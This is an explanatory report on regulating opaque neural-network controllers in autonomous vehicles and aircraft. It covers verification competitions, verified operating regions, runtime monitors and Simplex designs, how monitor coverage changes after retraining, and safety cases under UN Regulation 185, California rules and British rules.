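Training can make a controller much easier to verify. In one problem, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and about two seconds to verify one whose training accounted for uncertainty in the robot's state. A regulator that wanted proofs could therefore reasonably ask developers to plan for verification before they train the network.

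### What a 94% solve rate means

VNN-COMP, a fast-growing annual competition, tests verification tools on networks alone, without equations of motion. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu rules, which once took up to several days each to verify, are now a standard set with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

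α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 constants to 138 million. The competitors vote on which problems to include, and the people who set the problems adapt them to what the tools can handle, so the result doesn't show that a tool could verify 94% of the controllers that companies want to put on the road. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for beginners, settled 46% of the checks.

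The size of a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the size of the input region matters at least as much. The network with 138 million constants classifies photographs, and its rules concern small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. In another set of problems, robots recognize objects indoors, and their answers must stay the same if the camera moves a tiny distance, such as the hundredth of a millimetre that a car at 30 m/s covers in a third of a microsecond.

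Verification quickly becomes harder as the allowed changes to the input grow, even for image classifiers trained to make it easier. One such network classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the test pictures that the answer would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network classified 57% correctly, and the answer could be proved stable for 35% under changes of up to 8/255.

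The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 checks settled, had none, although the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote it over two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program could confirm. Until then, a regulator could ask for the same result from two tools that don't share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN wouldn't qualify as a pair, since both use the same library to calculate bounds.

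### What the proofs leave out

A rule for a camera-based controller might be "if a pedestrian is in the road, brake". To verify it, a tool needs a mathematical description of every image with a pedestrian in the road, and nobody has one. Existing rules avoid this problem by starting from a particular picture. In one benchmark from the competition, the task is to determine whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object after any small change to the picture. A proof shows that slight noise won't make the detector lose that object, but it doesn't cover a different pedestrian or the same one wearing a raincoat.

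Some researchers use a second neural network to generate the input images. In one set of problems, five numbers control a generated picture of a vehicle ahead, and a verification tool proves that a network estimates the distance correctly for a whole range of those numbers. The proof then has to handle five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the hard part becomes showing that real roads look like those pictures.

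Closed-loop proofs also depend on how well the equations describe the machine. The reachability competition includes a controller that has half a second to bring a leaning pendulum to within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright, and must then keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller succeeds, assuming it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. But immrax found a case in which the same network fails, assuming it updates its command continuously. On a real car, worn brakes or a wet road could matter far more than this difference in timing.

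Rounding creates another gap, because the proofs are usually about exact numbers, while computers round their results. Katz and colleagues let Reluplex round too, because exact arithmetic is typically at least ten times slower, and they acknowledge that this means their proofs are not fully guaranteed. Ladner and colleagues say that earlier competitions tolerated small errors, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, this can still happen. A counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 earns full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize tools that gave the opposite answer. Borderline cases can also depend on the software that runs the network.

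The practical solution is to prove a rule with a safety margin. The small controller at the start of this section has no margin, because $u$ is exactly 0 whenever $x_2$ is 0. If compressing the network to fit a cheaper chip changed the weight of $x_1$ in $h_2$ from 1 to 0.99, the car would accelerate slightly at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the proof would no longer apply.

Finally, a proof about one vehicle may not hold in traffic, even if every car runs the same verified controller. The proof applies to each copy only while its assumptions hold, and other copies can break them. For example, the cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead brakes at about 2 m/s². If the first follower responds by braking harder than that, the proof covers that follower but not the cars behind it.

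### Permitting only the verified region

A proof that covers only some inputs can still be useful if the controller operates only on those inputs. Suppose a regulator wants the small controller to brake at 0.5 or more, so that $u \le -0.5$. The requirement fails when $x_2$ is 0, but it always holds when $x_2$ is at least 0.5, because $u$ is then at most −1 if $x_1 \ge x_2$ and at most −0.5 otherwise. The permit could therefore allow the controller to act only when $x_2 \ge 0.5$. This excludes some safe inputs, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where $u$ is −0.6, but the condition is easy to check while driving.

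The reachability results could lead to operating conditions in the same way:

| Task | Starting states in the problem | Starting states with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | Up to 0.28 m/s in each direction | Up to 0.14 m/s (JuliaReach) |
| Cart balancing a pole, 10 seconds | Cart within 0.1 m of the centre, pole within 0.1 radians of upright | 40% of each range (CORA) |
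| Small drone climbing to a set height, 5 seconds | Within 0.4 m and 0.4 m/s of a reference state | All (CORA, CROWN-Reach); 1% of each range (JuliaReach) |
| Aircraft descending towards another, 10 seconds | Descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second | Only 19.5, if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way (CORA, CROWN-Reach) |

For the spacecraft, the condition would be to halve the original maximum speed in each direction at the start of docking. JuliaReach's 1% result for the drone reflects the limits of the tool rather than the controller, since two other tools proved the whole region. A regulator should still exclude any state without a proof, but a better tool may later justify a wider permit without a change to the machine.

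In the aircraft tests, at a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety if the pilot responds moderately but found a violation if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way, so pilot training could be part of the operating condition. The tools checked only those four descent rates. A permit for every rate up to 19.5 would go beyond the proof, which doesn't cover 18 or even 19.4.

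For a controller with a few inputs, a company can cover a useful range by dividing it into small boxes and checking each one. The cruise-control proof covers a band of speeds only 0.2 m/s wide for each car. Covering speeds from 20 to 35 m/s for both cars would take 75 × 75 = 5,625 boxes for each range of gaps, or about five hours at three seconds per box. Some boxes would fail, and the permit would leave them out. This approach is hopeless for camera images, because even the simplified object detector has 8,112 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{8112}$ boxes.

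Retraining a controller invalidates its old proofs. For small controllers, however, repeating five hours of computation is far easier than driving another 275 million miles to rebuild operating experience.

The vehicle also has to determine whether it is inside the verified region. If its radar can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the permitted range of speeds has to be 0.5 m/s narrower at each end than the verified range. A single verified box 0.2 m/s wide would leave no permitted speeds, so the boxes have to join up into a much larger region.

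If every state the car can reach after five seconds is back inside the verified region, a five-second proof applies again, and the car is safe for as long as the assumptions hold. Without proof that the car returns to this region, the permit needs to specify what the car does before the five seconds are over. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems that test a closely related property for nine control tasks, each with two to six measured quantities.

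Even then, the leader could brake at 6 m/s² and force the car outside the permitted region without any error by the controller. A driver or a simpler component then has to take over, and the edge of the region has to leave enough room to stop the car.

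## Can a simpler component keep an opaque controller within limits?

A small, readable program can check every command from a learned controller before it reaches the brakes or steering, and a simple backup can take over when the check fails. Engineers call this runtime assurance and the checking program a runtime monitor. They verify the monitor and the backup instead of the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach as a practical complement to testing while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. Runtime assurance works best for limits on quantities the vehicle can measure directly, such as speed or position. Preventing crashes is harder, because the monitor then has to detect what is on the road.

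### One command at a time

Take a car that is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds, and the backup is a full stop at 6 m/s². If the brakes take half a second to respond, the backup needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 43.3 metres. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and speed after that command.
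3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup brakes.

Suppose the obstacle is 46 metres away. If the controller proposes to hold the car's speed, the car will have 44 metres left, which is enough to stop, so the command passes. If it proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will need 44.5 metres to stop but have slightly less than 44, so the backup brakes instead. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the same sequence of predicting, checking and switching.

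The monitor has to act well before a collision. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent a collision if the car needs more than 30 metres to stop. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the safe region, which excludes collisions, from a smaller recovery region, in which the backup can always keep the system safe. Control switches to the backup at the edge of the recovery region.

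This arrangement of controller, monitor and backup is called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update them during operation. Jackson and colleagues cite a similar design in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

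In the traditional version, the backup stays in control forever once it has taken over. This would work poorly for a taxi, because braking for something as harmless as a plastic bag could permanently remove the network from control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the network and can also retrain it during operation. A regulator could accept returning control much more easily than retraining, which produces a new controller while passengers are on board.

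A monitor can also adjust a command instead of rejecting it. One way is to define a safety margin $h$, which is positive inside the safe region, and limit how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

If $h$ is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, its descent rate may not exceed $\alpha h$. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 m/s when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, but at only 10 m/s at 100 metres. The limit tightens smoothly as the aircraft descends, and it hardly affects the controller far from the minimum. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies such functions to the VISTA F-16, a test jet.

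### Who checks the backup?

Engineers usually make the backup simple enough to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

A fixed manoeuvre may not suit crowded airspace, so another approach is to check each escape plan during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it has a complete plan for staying safe afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this works even when the backup controller is also an unverified neural network. In their case study, groups of F-16s avoided collisions although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The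 proof depends on accurate predictions of how the aircraft will move.

### How fog becomes a speed limit

A regulator can turn the recovery region into an operating condition. A car with detection range $d$, reaction time $\tau$ and braking rate $b$ can stop for a stationary obstacle if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Solving for the speed gives the highest safe value:

$$v_{\max} = b\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2d}{b}} - \tau\right)$$

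With a detection range of 60 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the speed limit is 24 m/s. The car travels 12 metres before it starts to brake and 48 metres while braking. If fog halves the detection range, the speed limit falls by about a third.

| Detection range | Braking rate | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 6 m/s² | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 30 m | 6 m/s² | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
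| 60 m | 3 m/s², as on a slippery road | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 30 m | 3 m/s² | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 10 m | 6 m/s² | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |

The last row could apply on a clear day. If parked cars hide pedestrians until they are 10 metres away, the range of the sensors makes no difference. On a narrow lane, if an approaching car also has to stop, each car has only half the available distance, so a sensor range of 60 metres allows a speed of 58 km/h.

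These limits remain valid after the network is retrained because they depend on measured braking and detection range, not on how the network works. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, a car travelling at 24 m/s will hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h. Detection range also varies with the object, since a truck is easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes. A cautious permit would use the range for the hardest object to detect and leave a margin for worn brakes.

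### The aviation standard

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions. They can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements, which gives aviation engineers a particular reason to want monitors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, proposes letting the network behave unexpectedly but preventing that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety.

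ASTM F3269 is an industry standard that applies this approach to drones with "complex functions". Cofer, who describes the 2017 edition, takes that term to include learned components. The standard's goal is for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept that a company with a suitable monitor can keep changing the complex function without recertifying the drone. This would greatly help a company that retrains its controller every few months, but the standard does not itself commit the FAA to accepting it.

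A monitor can check a network's inputs for unfamiliar conditions, its internal activity for unusual patterns, or its outputs for commands outside fixed bounds. It can also check the aircraft instead of the network, for example by comparing the aircraft's position with the edge of a permitted area. This last method suits an opaque controller best because nobody has to interpret the network's internal activity.

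In February 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued draft guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, which assists or works with people instead of replacing them. An industry committee was also drafting a standard, AS6983, that would require representative training data for stated operating conditions and evidence that the trained model has no unintended behaviour. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) saw two realistic starting points. If a function's failure would have only minor effects, developers could test the network as a black box. For more critical functions, they could use small networks with a few measured inputs and rule out unintended behaviour by formal proof or very dense testing. He thought large vision networks could not yet meet such requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel ran into the same conflict with existing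 standards in a case study of a network that reads airport runway signs.

### Two trials with bad networks

Boeing gave Cofer's team the problem of steering an aircraft along a runway with a network that estimates the centre line's position from camera images. Three monitors made the same estimate without machine learning, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system used whichever estimate it rated most reliable to predict how far the aircraft would stray before it could stop. It could then order the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

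The team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to maintain safety in both cases.

A later demonstration used two aircraft, one of which played the intruder. When they came into conflict, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed an escape route. The monitor predicted both routes and the intruder's path, checked whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selected a route. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

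*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a live demonstration of a learned Boeing collision-avoidance system at an airport in Washington State in 2021. It concludes that the system needed a monitor because of its "relatively high number of failures". Cofer also reports a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which found that the network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

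Both trials are good evidence that a monitor can catch gross faults, but Cofer doesn't give failure rates for either, so we can't tell how often a monitor would miss a subtle one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural-network wingman that requires, in addition to the monitor, a human safety pilot, daylight and a simulation of every scenario beforehand.

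### The monitor also has to detect the obstacle

In the collision-avoidance trial, the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio. Pedestrians and fallen branches don't, so a car's monitor has to find them with sensors. If the monitor and the main controller get their list of obstacles from the same neural network, both will miss any pedestrian that the network leaves off the list.

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't do all of this at once. For example, a monitor might use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and brake when at least 10% of the pulses return from within the stopping distance. It would then miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would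 brake for snowflakes. A program that can distinguish snow from motorcycles would solve the problem but would be much harder to verify.

Existing systems give up one of these properties. Automatic emergency braking intervenes rarely, but it may brake too late to prevent the crash. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict when the first is likely to be wrong. Such a monitor may be useful, but it gives engineers a second opaque component to assess, and fog on the camera affects both models because they receive the same inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies of learned components often share faults, and favours combining different algorithms or sensors.

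### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller find evidence that its action is safe, which they call a certificate, and that the monitor only check this evidence. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

To continue driving ahead, the controller selects LiDAR points that show a clear road. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the line between the sensor and the surface that reflected the pulse. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If all three checks pass, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

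The controller can leave out points that it classifies as snow. If it wrongly leaves out a branch, the monitor rejects the certificate because it has a hole where the branch is. The controller can't fill the hole with invented points, because the design requires the sensor to sign its readings digitally.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear, and rejected them when the researchers made the controller filter out the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with the controller's 2,162, and the researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. The trial involved no machine learning, and the software assumed the car was always travelling at top speed.

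The certificate can prove only what the geometry supports. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole in the points, so the car would stop for both. A tall, thin pole could fit between the points and be missed. A bug in the controller could also produce a bad certificate on an empty road and cause a needless stop.

Jackson and colleagues see a more basic conflict with end-to-end networks, because they assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design. This assumption seems stricter than necessary for the LiDAR check. A separate program could select the points for an opaque network, since the certificate is evidence about the road, not about why the network chose its action. But the method would not extend to judgments such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, which no set of sensor readings can prove.

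### When stopping is the wrong response

A monitor that rejects every command meets its own safety standard but is useless. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) uses this extreme case to show that a safety guarantee means little without a measure of performance.

Stopping isn't always safe on a real road, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. The risk is higher on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as Cruise's 2023 crash showed. A fault that makes a whole fleet stop at once would also block roads. Handing control to a human isn't a general solution, because people pay less attention after a long time with nothing to do.

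A simple monitor can raise false alarms very often. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a simple LiDAR monitor on a simulated car and recorded false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds if they are evenly spread. They probably come in clusters, but a passenger would still find such a car intolerable. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but might miss more real dangers.

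### A better controller can make a less safe car

Monitors seem to let a fleet prove its safety without driving hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose a controller creates a dangerous situation once every 10,000 km, and the monitor fails to handle one in 1,000 of them. The car should then crash once every 10 million km. Engineers could measure the two rates separately with far less driving, and after updating the controller they would need to remeasure only the first.

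A monitor's coverage, the share of dangers it prevents, depends on which dangers the controller creates. Popov and Strigini showed in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010) that you can't define a checker's coverage without specifying the component, or range of components, that it checks.

A hypothetical monitor prevents 95% of collisions with large obstacles and 10% of collisions with thin ones. Per million km, the old controller heads for 90 large obstacles and 10 thin ones, so the car hits 4.5 large and 9 thin obstacles, for a total of 13.5 crashes. After retraining, the controller heads for 10 large obstacles and 20 thin ones. Crashes rise to 18.5 per million km, even though dangerous situations fall from 100 to 30.

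Terrosi and colleagues observed this effect in simulation. They saved a driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with different routes and amounts of traffic. They then replayed the runs with a LiDAR monitor that used no machine learning and could apply the brakes in the last two seconds before a crash. These are the results for three of the stages, with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road:

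| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. An engineer who assumed the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

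The monitor still made every version safer. The cars were far worse than any a company would put on the road, and the test could not include crashes caused by false alarms, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect exists and that a safety argument can't assume it is absent.

Retraining can raise the car's crash rate only if it makes some kinds of danger more frequent. Nobody can list the mistakes that retraining adds to an opaque network, so, as Terrosi and colleagues conclude, engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every update.

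That conclusion conflicts with the goal of ASTM F3269, which is to let the complex function change without recertification. Whether that goal is reasonable depends on what the monitor has to prevent. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) argues that an extremely simple component can plausibly be claimed to be perfect after extensive analysis. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a permitted area might be simple enough. It needs the drone's position, its speed and a reliable backup that can turn the drone back. If it catches every approach to the boundary, it doesn't matter which mistakes send the drone there. A company could reasonably retrain the controller behind such a monitor without repeating the whole approval, as long as the way the drone moves and the backup stay the same.

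The specification of a monitor for preventing crashes doesn't cover every hazard, such as thin poles or obstacles that appear too late. Even if the monitor's code is flawless, retraining the controller can make the car encounter these hazards more often. A permit for a car with such a monitor should require new tests of the controller and monitor together after each update, and the old coverage figure shouldn't be used to justify expanding the fleet.

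## How does a safety case turn evidence into permitted operating conditions?

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence into one argument for one stated use, which becomes the operating conditions in the permit. No single kind of evidence covers a whole car, because operating records provide little information about rare deaths, mathematical proofs cover only small networks, and a monitor can react only to what it detects. If a piece of evidence fails, the argument also shows which conditions depended on it. This works well when the failure can be traced to something measurable, such as low sun, but badly when nobody can tell why an opaque controller failed.

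### One claim, taken apart

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Many safety engineers also write down defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate a claim if true.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car is safe at up to 50 km/h in daylight in district D. The words need definitions first. "Daylight" could mean at least 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, which the car can measure. "Safe" could mean no more injury crashes per kilometre than a competent and careful human driver would have on the same streets. The company then divides the claim:

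| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within the distance at which it detects a person | Brake tests, and detection tests with dark-clothed dummies at 30 metres | Low sun shortens the detection range |
| The network recognizes the people and vehicles in D | Tests on pictures from D that played no part in training | The pictures include no children on scooters |
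| The car copes with the traffic situations in D | Simulations, track tests, and 400,000 km with a safety driver | Simulated cyclists behave differently from real ones |
| The car stops safely before conditions leave the permitted range | Tests of the light sensor, the map and the pull-over manoeuvre | A storm darkens the street before the car finds a place to stop |
| Every car matches the one the company tested | Software signatures and maintenance records | A garage fits a replacement camera at the wrong angle |

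The first sub-claim is simple arithmetic. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so a detection range of 30 metres leaves a margin of 7 metres. The last sub-claim is easy to forget. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the industry body MISRA, sets out one version of the argument over a vehicle's whole life, from development through maintenance to decommissioning.

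An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims can only be sure of at least 75% confidence that all five are true, because in the worst case the 5% doubts don't overlap and add up to 25%. There is also some doubt about whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the main claim.

### When one piece of evidence fails

If new tests at sunset showed a detection range of only 16 metres when the sun is low and straight ahead, the stopping formula would give a top speed of 40 km/h. The regulator could then lower the limit to 40 km/h for those hours and leave it at 50 km/h for the rest of the day, without requiring any other change to the safety case.

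A fault in the simulator undermines more of the evidence. If real cyclists swerve around parked vans and the simulated ones never do, every simulated result involving cyclists is in doubt, whatever the time of day. Changing the permitted hours would not solve the problem. The company could put safety drivers back in the cars, or keep to streets with separate cycle lanes until it has repeated the tests.

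Operating limits are hardest to set when the cause of a failure is unknown. Suppose a car fails to brake for a woman who crosses at sunset carrying an umbrella. With readable software, engineers could trace which check rejected her. With an opaque network, they have to restage the scene with and without the umbrella, in low sun and in shade. The cause matters because a permit can prohibit driving in low sun but can't keep pedestrians from carrying umbrellas. Until the tests separate the two explanations, a cautious regulator has to assume the one that affects more of the permitted conditions.

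Retraining the network reopens the first three rows of the table, because detection range depends on the network too. The brake tests survive.

### What the standards ask for in place of code review

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case must cover, including machine learning, maintenance, and other road users. It also lists common mistakes and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. For a learned component, the developer has to argue that the training and test data suit the intended use, and that changes to the component haven't invalidated the case. A company could satisfy the standard with a safety case that covers only driving on a single street at 20 km/h.

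AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, focuses on the learned component. Engineers start from a hazard to the whole vehicle and work out what the network must do to avoid it. They then justify the data, the training, the tests and the installation in the vehicle, with a written argument at each stage. The data for final verification must be independent of the data used in development, since a network can score well on images used to develop it and badly on new ones.

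In district D, the car has seven metres between detecting a person and having to brake, which it covers in half a second. If the network processes ten pictures a second, it gets about five chances to find the person. The requirement for the network could therefore be "find every pedestrian in at least one of five successive pictures".

If the network missed 10% of pictures at random, it would miss all five in only one encounter in 100,000. But successive pictures look almost the same, and whatever hides a person in one will probably hide her in the next. The developer therefore has to test whole encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the network fails in no more than one encounter in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

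The method lets a reviewer trace a network's requirements, though not its weights. The reviewer can at least ask why the company chose five pictures or where its pedestrian data came from. But the method doesn't reveal dangers that nobody turned into a requirement.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which make the safety case a central part of approval. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Regulation belongs to a 1958 treaty under which the EU, Japan, South Korea and others recognize each other's approvals, and it binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China, and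 each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, isn't in force yet. According to the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The likely date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a period of roughly one month.

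Older vehicle rules often prescribe a test and a pass mark. Newer rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles on the road, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), an automated driving system may not pose an unreasonable risk and has to drive at least as well as a careful, competent person would. This standard has no numerical threshold. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and does not favor any approach.

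The result can depend on which driver the car is compared with. Guidance attached to an older UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, describes a reference driver for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out of the lane, or the car ahead brakes. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 0.774 g. From 50 km/h, such a driver would need about 29 metres to stop, even if the brakes reached full force at once. The car in district D needs 23 metres, which is comfortably better, but it might still do worse than a careful driver who slows down on seeing a ball roll into the street.

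Makers need an audited safety management system that covers the automated driving system from design to retirement. The audit checks, for instance, whether someone investigates near misses and has the authority to stop a release. This lets a regulator inspect how the company manages safety even when the network itself is unreadable, but a well-run company can still train a network with a dangerous fault.

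Makers test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that their simulators are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the authority may then demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors may choose scenarios inside the operating conditions, at their edge or outside them. For district D, a scenario at the edge would be a wise choice, such as one set on a dark afternoon or on the last street before the boundary. According to the same drafts, no single measure, such as the number of scenario types, can reliably show how well the tests cover the real world.

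After launch, makers must monitor their vehicles, record safety-relevant data and report significant events. One reportable event is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, when the car needs one. But SAE, an engineering association, points out in a comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the text doesn't require a report under this heading if the car stops in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that halts on a tram line could therefore go unreported in this category, though a crash would be reported.

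*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, summarizes the draft's sections on general requirements, interactions with users, duties of manufacturers, testing, the safety case and monitoring after launch. The summary lists no limit on the size of a fleet or its share of traffic. That fits the usual form of type approval, which covers a design and every vehicle that conforms to it. A country or city that wants a fleet cap has to set it under its own permit law.

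So far, the rules do not treat opacity as a special case either. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the forum examine end-to-end driving models, citing the difficulty of seeing how they make decisions and of finding causes after an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to Japan's summary of the responses, governments and companies largely answered that Regulation No. 185 already applies to such models, though they recognized that explaining failures is important.

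Under one guidance proposal, a maker whose car helps to cause a collision during testing must analyse the root cause and show how it has dealt with it before the car can be approved. This is hard when nobody can read the network's logic. The maker's best available answer may be that it added 5,000 similar scenes to the training data and the car now passes. An authority should accept that answer only if the car also passes tests on scenes the maker has not seen.

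Parts of the regulatory framework are also unfinished. Britain found that some requirements in the Regulation had no matching provisions for assessing them, and it listed "area of operation" among the undefined terms. The guidance document that should settle many of these points will be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

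### California and Britain

California also requires a safety case, but as part of an application to test or run a service in the state. The motor vehicle department can therefore limit the permit to the streets that the safety case covers. The department's draft of April 2025 proposed 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles before a company could move to the next stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a mishap is only enough to show that mishaps happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Deaths are much rarer than that, so nearly all the evidence about the risk of death must come from the rest of the safety case.

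US federal law imposes no such duty. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the government's Statement of Safety Principles, which is still a draft. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim is harder for a large fleet to meet, because a robotaxi that drives exactly as safely as a careful human could still add crashes if it replaced bus journeys.

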